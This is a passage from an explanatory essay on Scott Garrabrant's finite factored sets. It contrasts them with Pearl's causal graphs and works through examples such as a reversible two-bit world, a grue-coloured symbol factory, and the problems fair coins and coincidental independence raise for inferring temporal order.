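cousin_it then asked what a scientist could conclude after inferring that X is before Y. Garrabrant said he didn't have a great answer, "which isn't a great sign", and then offered some possibilities. Reasoners are more likely to know X without Y than Y without X. Anything that is useless for learning about Y is also useless for learning about X. And if some causal graph without deterministic variables captures all the independences in the data, and X and Y are both in it, then a path of arrows leads from X to Y.

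Only the claim about paths is causal, and it applies only where such a graph exists. The original envelope story has no such graph, because Alice's knowledge is a function of Bob's. So Garrabrant gives up the word "causal" for cases like this one and keeps "time". One of his reasons is that agents collect information over time, so later variables tend to contain more information. This describes learning reasonably well, but the forgetful Alice is a counterexample.

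### Two copies of one variable

In the podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), Daniel Filan asked how much the dispute with Pearl depends on some variables being exact functions of others. Garrabrant said that his "true crux" was instead variable non-realism. If X and X′ are copies of each other, he said, it makes no sense to ask which of them a third variable Y depends on.

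In a thermostat system, for example, a sensor sends a signal, X, down a wire to a boiler, and Y is whether the boiler is on. The same signal drives a display in the hall, X′. A causal graph of this system has arrows from X to X′ and from X to Y, but none from X′ to Y. This means that the boiler responds to the signal and not to the display, even if the two always match. Most people would agree, and an experiment could support their view. If somebody tapes a false number over the display, the boiler carries on as before, but if somebody sends a false signal down the wire, the boiler reacts.

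Garrabrant can describe this experiment too but, as with the switch and the lamp, only by including worlds in which the signal and the display differ. Garrabrant and colleagues' method for converting causal graphs into factored spaces adds such worlds automatically. Suppose that each of the three variables has two values. The method gives the signal one factor and the display two, one for what it would show if the signal were high and one for what it would show if the signal were low. The boiler gets two factors of the same kind. The history of X contains only the signal's factor, while the histories of X′ and Y each contain that factor and two of their own. X is therefore strictly before both X′ and Y, and X′ is not before Y, as the graph implies.

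The disagreement is about which worlds to count as possible. Christiano defended Garrabrant's stricter standard by arguing that decisions shouldn't depend on what happens in obviously impossible worlds. He suggested that to reason about such a world, we can start from a more naive state of knowledge in which it still seems possible. Garrabrant tentatively agreed, and thought this pointed to the largest disagreement between his theory of time and Pearl's.

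Christiano's argument is convincing for the thermostat, because displays do fail and a model that omits this is merely incomplete. The argument is harder to apply when we don't know in advance which experiments we will want to consider. A graph with an arrow from X to Y covers every way of changing X by hand, including ways nobody has imagined, while a factored set covers only those its set of worlds includes.

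### What this costs for interventions

Pearl represents an intervention with the operator do(X = x), which replaces whatever normally determines X with the fixed value x and leaves every other mechanism in the graph alone. Chris van Merwijk asked in a 2022 online post what the equivalent is for finite factored sets. Garrabrant had already offered Filan part of an answer. In a factored set, each world amounts to a list of factor values, and we can imagine changing one value while keeping the others. He said the factorisation is, in this sense, a theory of intervention.

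This works well for factors, but many variables we want to change are not factors. In the rain and pavement example, wetness depends on one factor for the weather and two for how the pavement would respond to it. On a dry day, if the pavement would have got wet in the rain, there are two ways to make it wet by changing a single factor. We can make it rain, or we can change what happens to the pavement when there is no rain, say with a hose.

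Pearl's operator corresponds to the hose, which wets the pavement whatever the weather and doesn't affect the rain. We can reproduce this in the factored set by changing only the factors that are in the history of wetness but not in the history of rain. To do so, we have to choose rain as the variable to hold fixed. If we instead held fixed how the pavement responds to the weather, the same procedure would change the rain. Garrabrant's definitions produce an order without a list of preferred variables, but this way of recovering Pearl's interventions requires one.

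### What it gains for abstraction

In return, the theory can handle detailed and coarse descriptions of the same thing together. Garrabrant told Filan that this was his main reason for wanting an alternative to Pearl. If a graph has a node for an agent, for example, there is no good place to add a coarser version of that agent, because it isn't clear which node should have the outgoing arrows.

In a factored set, a coarse variable is never strictly after the finer variable it summarises. For example, the temperature of a gas is a function of the energies of its particles, so any set of factors that determines all the energies also determines the temperature. The history of the temperature is therefore contained in the history of the energies, which means the temperature can't be strictly after them.

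Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with other approaches to the problem. Research on causal abstraction usually builds a separate causal model for each level and then defines transformations between the models. Other researchers have added deterministic constraints to a single causal model, but only for a fixed list of variables, and without a rule for reading off which variables are independent. An extension of d-separation, called D-separation, allows nodes that are functions of their direct causes, but it misses one of the independences in the earlier example of a list of measurements and its mean.

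Filan objected that exact functions may be rare in practice, since people's models of the world are often wrong. Garrabrant replied that high-level models contain exact functions even when the world doesn't. Two calculators are separate physical objects and either might break, but in a simple model they always give the same answer. This is a fair defence, but it conflicts with how his theory handles copies. The simple model leaves out the worlds in which one calculator breaks, and we would need those worlds to ask what happens if somebody tampers with one calculator.

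### A reversible world of two bits

The choice of factors, which everyone in the dispute has so far taken for granted, can reverse the order, as it does in reversible relatives of the Game of Life. When cousin_it raised this problem, Garrabrant answered with a world of only two bits, a and b. At each step, a stays the same and b becomes a XOR b, so the states 00 and 01 stay the same, while 10 and 11 swap.

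Let b′ be the second bit after one step. The old state (a, b) and the new state (a, b′) each identify the world, and every combination of values is possible in both, so each gives a factorisation. The histories are as follows.

| Variable | History if the factors are a and b | History if the factors are a and b′ |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | a |
| b | b | a and b′ |
| b′ | a and b | b′ |

If we take the bits of the old state, a and b, as the factors, b has only itself in its history. Flipping either a or b changes b′, so the history of b′ contains both factors, and b is strictly before b′. If we instead take the bits of the new state, a and b′, as the factors, b′ has only itself in its history. The old bit b equals a XOR b′, so its history contains both factors, and b′ is now strictly before b.

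Garrabrant answered that probabilities can decide between the two factorisations. Suppose a is 1 with probability 0.3 and b is 1 with probability 0.4, independently. Then b′ is 1 with probability 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46. If a and b′ were independent, both would be 1 with probability 0.3 × 0.46, or about 0.14. But both are 1 exactly when a is 1 and b is 0, which has probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The distribution therefore fits only the factorisation by the old state.

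However, this works only because we assumed the bits were independent at the start. If we chose a and b′ independently and worked out b from them, the same reasoning would favour the new state and the reversed order. Physicists face a similar choice and, as cousin_it pointed out, usually get a direction of time by calling an improbable large-scale state the beginning. Garrabrant's theory gets it from independence.

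Running the two-bit world for one more step raises another difficulty, even with the old state as the factors. The second bit becomes a XOR b′, which is b again. Its history therefore contains only b, which puts it strictly before b′ in the derived order, although b′ is its own value one step earlier. Garrabrant's reply to cousin_it covers this kind of case. He said that when later events are independent, they are just the initial state reappearing, and for a variable non-realist the second bit at the start and the second bit after two steps are the same variable. A causal graph would treat them as separate variables, with b′ between them. It would predict that flipping b′ changes the later copy but not the earlier one. But the rules of this world never allow b′ to be flipped on its own, so for Garrabrant there is no such world to consider.

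### Translating between factored sets and causal graphs

If the two theories differ only in these special cases, it should be possible to translate between them in most others. Bostock's 2024 post attempts this for Bayes nets, which are causal graphs used only to summarise independence. Three variables allow 25 such graphs, which fall into 11 groups whose members imply the same independences. For finite factored sets, Bostock records which combinations of the variables share factors. A factor may be common to all three variables or to exactly two of them. Since there are three possible pairs, this gives four yes-or-no questions and 16 possible patterns.

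Bostock matches each pattern with a set of graphs that one distribution can satisfy together. The original hope was to use one graph per pattern, but a distribution can fit several graphs with different implications. In the earlier example of freezing and the two temperature scales, the two independences fit different chains of arrows, and no single graph expresses both without adding something false. There are 15 of these sets of graphs, so one distinction between patterns disappears. When each pair of variables has a factor that the third lacks, the graphs can't show whether all three also share a factor.

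*Finite Factored Sets to Bayes Nets Part 2* (2024), also by Bostock, defines a translation in each direction and shows that nothing further changes after one round trip. The first round trip can add an independence, however. Suppose one graph makes A and C independent causes of B, and another makes A and B independent causes of C. In a distribution that fits both graphs, A is independent of B and of C separately but may still depend on the two together. After translation into shared factors and back, A is independent of the pair, because factored sets obey the composition rule and single distributions need not.

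Both translations assume much more than Bostock first realised. When a reader questioned one of the steps, Bostock explained that we must be able to work out every factor in a variable's history from the variable's value. The envelope story meets this condition as long as nobody makes mistakes, but b′ in the two-bit world does not, because we can't work out a or b from a XOR b alone. Three thermometers with independent errors don't meet it either. They share one factor, the true temperature, so the translation implies that once we know one reading, a second doesn't help us predict the third. But it does help, because it improves our estimate of the true temperature.

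Noise also causes trouble for causal graphs. Another reader noted that if the true chain is A → B → C, noisy measurements of the three variables generally won't fit a chain. Bostock replied that we can infer the direction of arrows only in patterns like A → B ← C, and that these survive because A and C stay independent even with separate noise added to each. But Bostock also gave an example that doesn't survive, in which one variable has two effects that jointly cause a fourth. With noisy measurements, the common cause no longer fully explains the correlation between its two effects, and correlations alone can't rule out that information passes between them through the fourth variable.

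## A coloured number and the inference of basic variables

In the reversible world of two bits, probabilities determined which state came first. Garrabrant hopes that the same kind of evidence can show which concepts are basic. His example is a symbol that is either 0 or 1, is either blue or green, and has an odd third property, "grue".

### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for a puzzle about induction, which he set out in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). In the usual version, an object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and no one does. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the same observations seem to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the two claims conflict about emeralds that no one examines before the date.

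Goodman argued that grue seems an artificial compound of green, blue and a date only to someone who starts with green and blue. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen would define green as "grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise", and would think green the artificial one. Goodman's solution was to prefer "green" because people have used it in far more past predictions, so on his view the difference lies in the history of our language rather than in the emeralds.

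Garrabrant's version replaces the date with the number. A symbol is grue if it is "a green zero or a blue one", as he put it to Filan, and bleen if it is a blue 0 or a green 1. If we write green as 1 and blue as 0, grue is the XOR of number and colour. Any two of the three properties determine the third. For example, a blue symbol is either a grue 1 or a bleen 0. The definitions alone therefore give no reason to call one of the three properties the compound.

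### What the probabilities show

Suppose a factory prints these symbols and chooses the number and the colour independently. It prints a 1 with probability 0.3 and uses blue ink with probability 0.6.

| Symbol | Grue or bleen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| blue 0 | bleen | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
| green 0 | grue | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |
| blue 1 | grue | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| green 1 | bleen | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |

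The probability of grue is 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.46. Of the four symbols, the blue 1 has all three of the properties "1", "blue" and "grue", and no other symbol has more than one. We can therefore test each pair of properties for independence by comparing 0.18, the probability of the blue 1, with the product of the two properties' probabilities.

| Pair | Probability if independent | Actual probability | Independent? |
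|---|---|---|---|
| number and colour | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.18 | yes |
| number and grue | 0.3 × 0.46 = 0.138 | 0.18 | no |
| colour and grue | 0.6 × 0.46 = 0.276 | 0.18 | no |

Somebody who knows nothing about the factory can run this test on a pile of symbols. Among the 1s, 60% are grue, and among the 0s only 40% are. A little over a hundred symbols are enough for that gap to reach twice its standard error. (The gap disappears if exactly half the symbols are blue, which is one of the ways fair coins cause trouble for the theory.)

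The test also works for people who think in terms of grue. If they record only number and grue, they will find the two correlated. But if they also compute the XOR of the two, they will find it independent of number. This XOR is colour, even if they have no word for it. So colour and grue differ statistically, even though their definitions are symmetrical. Garrabrant concludes that number and colour are more primitive than grue, and that this primitiveness is "part of what it means to be a good concept".

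### Models with hidden structure

To turn this into a general method, Garrabrant needs a way to infer order from independence. He doesn't look for a factorisation of the observed worlds, here the four symbols, because two situations can differ without looking different, as in the rain and pavement example.

Instead he looks for a *model*, made up of a finite factored set and a map from its worlds to the observed ones. Several underlying worlds may map to the same observed world, and an observed world may have no underlying world. The map lets us treat any variable on the observed worlds as a variable on the underlying ones. For example, two underlying worlds agree on colour if the map sends them to symbols of the same colour. Every observed variable therefore has a history in the model.

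The evidence is an *orthogonality database*, which is a pair of lists. One list contains statements that X is orthogonal to Y given Z, and the other contains statements that it is not. To compile the lists from data, we assume that the probabilities are in general position and count every independence as orthogonality and every dependence as a lack of it. A model satisfies the database if every statement on both lists is true in it. We can infer that X is strictly before Y only if this holds in every model that satisfies the database.

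Adding a statement to the database can rule out models but cannot add any, so new statements don't overturn an earlier conclusion. However, if the statements contradict one another, no model satisfies them and every conclusion follows trivially, so one must also find at least one model. Filan asked how anyone would know that a real distribution has the structure the theory requires. Garrabrant answered that one can interpret every independence as orthogonality and check for a contradiction.

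In the later version of the theory, Garrabrant and colleagues require a model only to reproduce the observed probabilities, not to get the orthogonality facts right. The one-factor model always does this, so the requirement alone can't establish any order among the variables. They therefore also define a *perfect map*, a model in which the chosen variables are structurally independent exactly when they are independent in the data. For the coloured symbol, the one-factor model isn't a perfect map, because number and colour both depend on its only factor.

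### The proof from two variables

Four observed worlds have 15 partitions, so a complete database would contain a verdict on 15³ = 3,375 combinations of X, Y and Z. Garrabrant needs only two of these verdicts to show that number is strictly before grue:

- Number is orthogonal to colour.
- Colour is not orthogonal to itself.

The second statement means only that colour varies. A variable is orthogonal to itself when its history is empty, which happens only if the variable is constant.

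Take any model that satisfies both statements. The proof has four steps:

1. Grue and colour together determine number, so every factor in number's history is in the history of grue or of colour.
2. Since number is orthogonal to colour, none of these factors is in colour's history. They are therefore all in grue's history, which means that number is before grue.
3. Number and grue together determine colour, so every factor in colour's history is in the history of number or of grue. By the previous step, it must be in grue's.
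4. Colour varies, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in grue's history but not in number's, so number is strictly before grue.

The same argument with number and colour exchanged shows that colour is also strictly before grue, provided that number varies. Neither number nor colour is before the other, because their histories are disjoint and nonempty. In general, if X and Y are binary variables, X is orthogonal to X XOR Y, and X XOR Y is not constant, then X is strictly before Y.

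Pearl's method lets us infer less from the same two variables. Number and grue are correlated, but the correlation alone doesn't show whether number affects grue, grue affects number, or something else affects both.

Pearl's method does much better if somebody adds colour as a third variable. The three variables then fit the pattern A → B ← C, with grue in the middle, so he can infer arrows from number and colour into grue. But his method gives an investigator no reason to consider colour, whereas Garrabrant's includes it automatically.

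Garrabrant's conclusion is also stronger when there may be hidden causes. Without causal sufficiency, the pattern in Pearl's theory shows that grue doesn't cause number, but a hidden common cause might still correlate the two. In a factored set model, every factor that affects number also affects grue, including any noise that enters number alone. This rules out a common cause that affects number and grue through separate noisy channels. Garrabrant acknowledged in his talk that Pearl can sometimes infer an order where he can't, and attributed this to Pearl's additional assumptions about variables.

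### A program that starts with grue

A programmer could produce symbols with the same probabilities by choosing grue first. The program makes a symbol grue with probability 0.46 and bleen otherwise. It then makes a grue symbol a 1 with probability 9/23, and a bleen symbol a 1 with probability 2/9. The digit and whether the symbol is grue together determine its colour. A blue 1 has probability 0.46 × 9/23 = 0.18, a green 1 has probability 0.54 × 2/9 = 0.12, and the probabilities of the other two symbols also match the factory's. Garrabrant's method puts grue last even though this program chooses it first.

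We can describe the program with three factors: whether the symbol is grue, what the number would be if it were grue, and what the number would be if it were bleen. Number and colour each depend on all three, so they are not orthogonal. They are independent only because the programmer used exactly the right fractions. If we raise 2/9 to 3/10, the probability of a blue 1 is still 0.18, but it would have to be about 0.19 for number and colour to be independent. In the factory, by contrast, number and colour stay independent whatever the probability of each.

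The assumption of general position excludes the program for this reason. Garrabrant and colleagues give the assumption some support by proving that two variables are structurally independent if they are independent throughout a neighbourhood, however small, of distributions that fit a factored space. An accidental independence therefore disappears under some small change in the probabilities.

This is a good reason to expect such accidents to be rare when nobody has chosen the probabilities. But it doesn't help when somebody has chosen them, as the programmer did, and the method then gets the order wrong. An observer who suspects this would need to look inside the program or change its settings, because they could never discover the mistake by collecting more symbols from the same program.

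### One order, many models

Even if we accept the inference, it doesn't identify a single set of factors. Here are three models of the coloured symbol.

| Factors | How they produce the symbol | History of number | History of colour | History of grue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| number, colour | directly | number | colour | number, colour |
| number, colour, a coin tossed elsewhere | the map ignores the coin | number | colour | number, colour |
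| two hidden bits a and b, colour | the number is 1 only if a and b are both 1 | a, b | colour | a, b, colour |

All three can reproduce the factory's probabilities. In the third, for example, a could be 1 with probability 0.5 and b with probability 0.6, which gives 0.3 for the number. We can also add as many ignored coins as we like. So if one model satisfies a database, infinitely many do, and we can't infer from the data how many factors there are.

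Number and colour are strictly before grue in all the models. But number isn't always the most basic variable, because in the third model the hidden bit a is strictly before it. So Garrabrant's method supports the claim that number is more basic than grue, without showing that number is basic in any absolute sense.

We could get a unique answer by banning hidden structure and requiring one underlying world for each symbol. Of the four factorisations of the four symbols, only the one into number and colour would then satisfy the database. But the ban would be hard to justify, and it would give a useful answer only for special distributions. Number and colour are independent only if the probability of a blue 0 times that of a green 1 equals the probability of a green 0 times that of a blue 1. Both products are 0.0504 in the factory, but they differ in most distributions.

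Suppose the probabilities of blue 0, green 0, blue 1 and green 1 are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. No two of number, colour and grue are now independent. One model that fits these probabilities puts number strictly before grue, and another puts grue strictly before number. The one-factor model gives all three properties the same history, so no strict order holds in every model and we can't infer one. The method can therefore rank colour above grue in the factory, but not where number and colour are even slightly correlated, unless other variables help.

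Garrabrant thinks it may be possible to infer more from the probabilities themselves. A model with n yes-or-no factors has n adjustable probabilities, while an arbitrary distribution over m observed worlds has m − 1. If m is greater than n + 1, the model can produce only a small part of the possible distributions. An observed distribution in that part would be evidence for the model, even if it contained no independences. He presents this as speculation and gives no procedure for it.

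He also suggests a version for filtered data. If the factory destroys every green 1 before anyone sees it, number and colour are correlated among the surviving symbols. A blue 1 has a probability of about 0.20, whereas independence would require about 0.14. Garrabrant would allow for this with a map that gives some underlying worlds no observed counterpart. This would admit more models, so it would support fewer conclusions.

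### A machine that responds to grue

Garrabrant has a longer example with three bits, in which he infers a chain of three variables. We can translate it into coloured symbols by adding a machine that puts each symbol in a left or a right tray. The machine usually sends grue symbols left and bleen symbols right, but it makes mistakes. There are now eight observed worlds, one for each combination of number, colour and tray. The database contains these facts:

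- Number is orthogonal to colour.
- The tray is orthogonal to number, and to colour, once we know whether the symbol is grue.
- The tray is not orthogonal to number or to colour when we don't know this.
- The tray still varies once we know whether the symbol is grue.

From these, Garrabrant proves that number is strictly before grue and that grue is strictly before the tray. We have already seen the proof of the first part. For the second, he shows that learning whether a symbol is grue makes all the factors behind number and colour depend on one another. Since the tray is orthogonal to number given grue, none of those factors can affect the tray while grue stays the same. But at least one of them does affect the tray, so it must do so by changing grue. Every factor that can change grue can therefore also change the tray. So the tray's history contains all of grue's history and at least one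 factor for the mistakes.

The example also shows how hidden structure can allow different error rates for grue and bleen symbols. Garrabrant's model has twelve underlying worlds for the eight observed ones. Its factors are number, colour and a three-way setting, which in our translation makes the machine always choose left, always choose right or follow grue. If these settings have probabilities 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85, the machine sends 95% of grue symbols and 10% of bleen symbols left, so it makes mistakes with 5% of grue symbols and 10% of bleen ones. A simpler model with a yes-or-no factor for whether the machine makes a mistake wouldn't fit, because this factor would have to be independent of number and colour, and the two error rates would then be equal.

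### Can a computer draw these inferences?

Garrabrant worked out both examples by hand, and in 2021 he didn't know whether the general problem is decidable. If it is, some program could take any database and any proposed order and always stop with the right answer. The problem is difficult because it concerns all models, and there are infinitely many.

A program could check the models one by one, starting with the smallest. If the order doesn't follow from the database, the program will eventually find a model that satisfies the database but lacks the order, and stop. If the order does follow, the program will search forever unless there is a limit on the size of the models it must check. Setting that limit would require a proof that every larger model has the same order relations as some model below the limit. The limit could depend on the number of observed worlds, but Garrabrant had no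 such bound.

Another approach is to search for proofs like the one about number and grue. This search can confirm an order but can't refute one. It is also unknown whether every order that follows has a proof of this kind. If so, a program could run both searches side by side, and one of them would always finish.

Efficiency is a separate problem, because the theory treats every partition as a variable. Eight observed worlds have 4,140 partitions, so a complete database for the sorting machine would contain about 71 billion verdicts. Garrabrant told Filan that ten yes-or-no variables, a modest number for a causal graph, have 1,024 worlds and an "obnoxiously huge" number of partitions. The proofs so far avoid this problem by using a few facts that a person had to choose carefully.

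In the same interview, he suggested this as a project for others. He thought somebody should be able to write a program that searches for proofs of a certain kind and finds new examples, even if the program had no practical use. The 2024 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues doesn't offer an inference algorithm or settle decidability, and no later publication seems to have done either by October 2026.

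### How far this answers Goodman

In his talk, Garrabrant hoped the theory could do for the claim that blue and grue are indistinguishable what Pearl did for the slogan that correlation doesn't imply causation. He has shown that in some circumstances the statistics favour colour, but Goodman's original riddle isn't one of them. In the riddle, the date plays the part of the number, and every emerald examined before the date arrives has the same value for it. It is as if the factory had so far printed only 0s. All the green symbols would be grue and all the blue ones bleen, so colour and grue would divide the observed worlds in the same way, and a variable non-realist would consider them the same variable.

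The proof can't be used here either, because it shows that colour is before grue only if number varies, and number hasn't varied yet. Once the factory starts printing 1s, the data may show that colour is more basic, but Goodman wanted to know what to predict before then.

A follower of Goodman could also object to how Garrabrant counts outcomes. To estimate a probability, we must decide which trials had the same outcome. If we treat two green 0s from different days as the same outcome, we are already using "green" rather than a word whose meaning changes with the date. Garrabrant doesn't need a list of variables, but he does need a set of observed worlds that recur from trial to trial. He told Filan that the method makes most sense for trials that can be repeated many times. Some of the judgement that used to go into choosing variables therefore goes into deciding what counts as a repetition.

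Philosophers who believe in natural properties will have a different complaint. Suppose a second factory chooses number and grue independently and works out the colour from them. Garrabrant's method would rank grue as more basic than colour. Lewis tied natural properties to fundamental physics, so he would have no reason to change his view of blue and grue because of how one factory works. If "basic" means basic to the process that produced the data, Garrabrant's answer is right for both factories. But then it can't explain why blue is a better concept than grue in general, unless most processes resemble the first factory.

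Woodward's criteria for choosing variables require a clear manipulation with unambiguous effects. This requirement doesn't favour number and colour over number and grue until we know which changes the process allows us to make separately. If we start with number and colour, grue is ambiguous to manipulate, because we can turn a grue symbol into a bleen one either by repainting it or by changing its number. If we start with number and grue, colour has the same problem, because we can change it either by altering grue and keeping the number or by altering the number and keeping grue.

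The sorting machine strengthens the case for grue. We can control which tray a symbol goes into either by repainting it or by changing its number, because the tray depends only on whether the symbol ends up grue. Colour alone would be a poor guide to the tray. Woodward judges variables by how well they serve causal explanation, so for him grue is the right variable for explaining the trays.

Garrabrant can agree with this. He suggests elsewhere in the paper that a good abstraction of something detailed should screen off the details from whatever an agent cares about. For somebody who cares about the trays, grue screens off number and colour from them. So a derived variable can be the more useful concept, which may be why he claims only that primitiveness is part of what makes a concept good. He also told Filan that the neurons of an artificial network might be like grue, if they are transformations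 of the variables the network is really using.

Eberhardt's argument that there may be no correct set of causal variables is harder to answer. It concerns systems with two equivalent causal descriptions, and the symbols with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 are a simple case. We can say that number affects colour, with a 4/7 chance of blue for a 0 and 2/3 for a 1, or that it affects grue, with a 3/7 chance of grue for a 0 and 2/3 for a 1. Both descriptions fit the data exactly, and we can translate one into the other. If we convert either into a factored set, colour and grue have the same history, so neither is more basic. To prefer colour, we would need evidence from outside this distribution, such as how the factory prints its symbols.

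## Fair coins and endless coin tosses

Garrabrant's method ranked colour above grue because number was independent of colour but not of grue. That difference disappears if the symbol factory prints exactly half its symbols in blue.

### What one fair coin does

Let N be a bit with any probability of being 1. Let C be a fair bit that is independent of N, and let G be N XOR C. When N is 0, G is the same as C, so it is 1 with probability 0.5. When N is 1, G is the opposite of C, so it is also 1 with probability 0.5. So G is independent of N. If C is instead 1 with probability q, then G is 1 with probability q when N is 0 and 1 − q when N is 1. These two probabilities are equal only if q is 0.5.

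So each fair bit adds another way to factorise the four worlds into two independent bits.

| Chance that N is 1 | Chance that C is 1 | Independent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | N and C |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | N and C, N and G |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | N and C, N and G, C and G |

In the middle row, the blue 0 and the green 0 each have probability 0.35, and the blue 1 and the green 1 each have probability 0.15. Replacing colour with grue in effect swaps the blue 1 with the green 1, and since these are equally likely, the probabilities stay the same.

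When all worlds are equally likely, every factorisation fits. A factor with m parts divides the worlds equally, so each part has probability 1/m. Multiplying these probabilities across all the factors gives one over the number of worlds, which is the probability of each world, as the product rule requires. Four tosses of a fair coin give sixteen equally likely worlds, so all the billions of factorisations of those worlds fit.

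If N and C are the factors, N and G are not orthogonal, because the histories of both contain N. This doesn't contradict the fundamental theorem, since N and G are independent only when C is fair. But if someone who has only the data records every independence as orthogonality, N is orthogonal to C and to G, and so, by the composition rule, to the pair (C, G). C and G together determine N, so N would have to be orthogonal to itself and therefore constant. Since N varies, no model satisfies the database.

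The earlier example of two fair bits showed that independence can break the composition rule. The uniform distribution on their four worlds breaks it in three ways, because each of the three questions (low or high, even or odd, outer or inner) is independent of each of the other two, but those two together determine its answer.

### Height and age

The proof from two variables shows that if a bit X is orthogonal to X XOR Y, and X XOR Y varies, then X is strictly before Y. A commenter on Garrabrant's talk pointed out that X is independent of X XOR Y whenever X and Y each have probability 0.5, even if they are correlated, and gave the example of being above median height and being above median age.

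Suppose the two are correlated in a group of 100 people as follows.

| | Above median age | Below median age |
|---|---|---|
| Above median height | 30 | 20 |
| Below median height | 20 | 30 |

The XOR is 1 for the 40 people who are above the median in height or age but not both. They make up 20 of the 50 taller people and 20 of the 50 shorter people, so the XOR is independent of height. They also make up 20 of the 50 older people and 20 of the 50 younger people, so it is independent of age. The same holds for any number in place of 30, because splitting at the medians always makes the taller, younger group the same size as the shorter, older group.

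If the database contains only the independence for height, we can infer that height is strictly before age. If it contains only the independence for age, we can infer that age is strictly before height. If it contains both, each variable would have to be strictly before the other, which is impossible, so no model fits.

A complete database would at least expose the contradiction, but Garrabrant's worked proofs use only a few facts, chosen by hand. Someone who checked only whether height was independent of the XOR would conclude that height comes before age and see no sign of a problem.

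### Is fairness a coincidence?

Garrabrant's defence is to assume general position, which rules out numerical coincidences such as a probability of exactly 0.5. The commenter accepted that such coincidences have measure zero, meaning that a probability drawn at random from a continuous range has no chance of hitting one. But the independence that the method relies on seems to be a coincidence too, and it is unclear why we should trust one kind and dismiss the other. Let X be whether somebody has a car on Monday, and Y whether they have one on Tuesday. X is independent of X XOR Y, which is whether anything changed, only if car owners are exactly as likely to lose their car as other people are to acquire one.

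Garrabrant replied that he claims only that orthogonality to the XOR implies the order, not the converse. He added that a distribution is in general position only relative to a structure. The structure with number and colour as factors has two adjustable probabilities. Number is independent of colour whatever those probabilities are, but it is independent of grue only when the ink is fair (or when number is constant). Relative to this structure, only the independence of number and grue is a coincidence, though both independences are coincidences among all distributions over the four symbols.

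This answer is coherent, but it means we can't check for general position until we have a structure in mind. We have to look for a structure that makes every observed independence unsurprising, and no factored set does this for fair ink.

The answer is also less convincing for medians than for coins. Garrabrant and colleagues' result about neighbourhoods implies that an accidental independence disappears under some small change in the probabilities. If we define "tall" as over 170 cm, and 170 cm happens to be the median, a few tall newcomers destroy the independence. If we instead define it as "above the median", we recalculate the cut-off when they arrive and the independence survives. Garrabrant could exclude variables whose definitions refer to the distribution, but researchers use such variables all the time.

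Researchers also make probabilities fair on purpose. If doctors toss a fair coin to decide who gets a drug, any yes-or-no trait the patients already had is independent of both the treatment and the XOR of the trait and the treatment. Treating 60% of the patients instead of half would easily fix this, but the researchers would have to know about the problem before running the trial.

Probabilities that express a state of knowledge raise a further worry, because under the principle of indifference one gives equal probabilities to possibilities one has no reason to distinguish, which produces values like 1/2 and 1/4. Garrabrant told Filan that neither his framework nor Pearl's treats rational probabilities "as something that just happens". The problem affects one of his intended applications, inferring an order among mathematical statements from the probabilities a reasoner gives them before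 proving or refuting them. For example, somebody who hasn't calculated two distant digits of π will give probability 0.5 to each being even, and also to the XOR of those two statements. Garrabrant expects cases like this to be common.

Filan thought the situation was even worse. If a computer assigns the probabilities, each is the output of some computation. There are only countably many computations but uncountably many real numbers, so general position seems to rule out every probability a computer could assign.

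I think this objection goes too far. The original factory's probabilities, 0.3 and 0.6, are rational, and they create no accidental independence. A finite set of worlds has finitely many combinations of variables to test, and each accidental independence requires the probabilities to satisfy a particular equation. Plenty of rational numbers satisfy none of these equations. So a computer's probabilities can be good enough for the method, but probabilities that come from indifference often won't be.

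Near-coincidences are also a problem in real data. The table assumes that 30% of symbols are 1s and shows how many symbols we need before the difference between the share of 1s that are grue and the share of 0s that are grue reaches twice its standard error.

| Share of blue ink | Share of grue among 1s | Share of grue among 0s | Symbols needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 40% | about 110 |
| 51% | 51% | 49% | about 12,000 |
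| 50.1% | 50.1% | 49.9% | about 1.2 million |

Somebody with a thousand symbols from the 51% factory will usually find that number appears independent of both colour and grue. The resulting database will be inconsistent, even though the underlying probabilities contain no exact coincidence. Garrabrant advised Filan to treat variables as orthogonal if they look independent in a lot of data. The amount of data needed depends on how close the probabilities are to an exact coincidence, which the investigator doesn't know.

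### Adding symmetries

Garrabrant proposes to remedy this by making fairness part of the structure. A *symmetric factored set* would be a factored set with a group of permitted swaps, each exchanging two parts of a factor or two whole factors. A distribution fits if it satisfies the product rule and stays the same under every permitted swap. For example, if we may swap heads with tails, the coin must be fair. If we may swap any two of five bits, as in the example he gave Filan, all five must have the same probability of being 1.

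Swaps between factors matter because repeated tosses of even a biased coin produce coincidental independences. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.3. Heads followed by tails and tails followed by heads both have probability 0.21. Given that the first two tosses differ, the first is therefore equally likely to be heads or tails. A third toss is then independent of its XOR with the first, although their conditional histories overlap.

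In a symmetric factored set with fair ink, number and grue are independent in every fitting distribution without being orthogonal, so the fundamental theorem fails as stated. Garrabrant accepts this and would reserve "orthogonal" for variables that share no factor, treating independence due to symmetry separately. We could then infer less about orthogonality from data. He told Filan that his sketch was "formal but wrong", and that of the possible extensions of the theory, he was most likely to work on this one himself.

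Even a finished version wouldn't restore a unique factorisation. One model of the fair-ink symbols has number and colour as factors and permits swapping blue with green. Another has number and grue as factors and permits swapping grue with bleen. Both swaps change a symbol's colour and keep its number. The two models fit exactly the same distributions, so they could not be told apart using data from the factory.

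Another commenter suspected that something more fundamental needs changing, and compared factors with the eigenvectors of a matrix, the directions it stretches without turning. If the matrix stretches two eigenvectors by different amounts, each direction is unique. But if it stretches them by the same amount, every direction in the plane through them is also an eigenvector, so the matrix determines only the plane, called an eigenspace.

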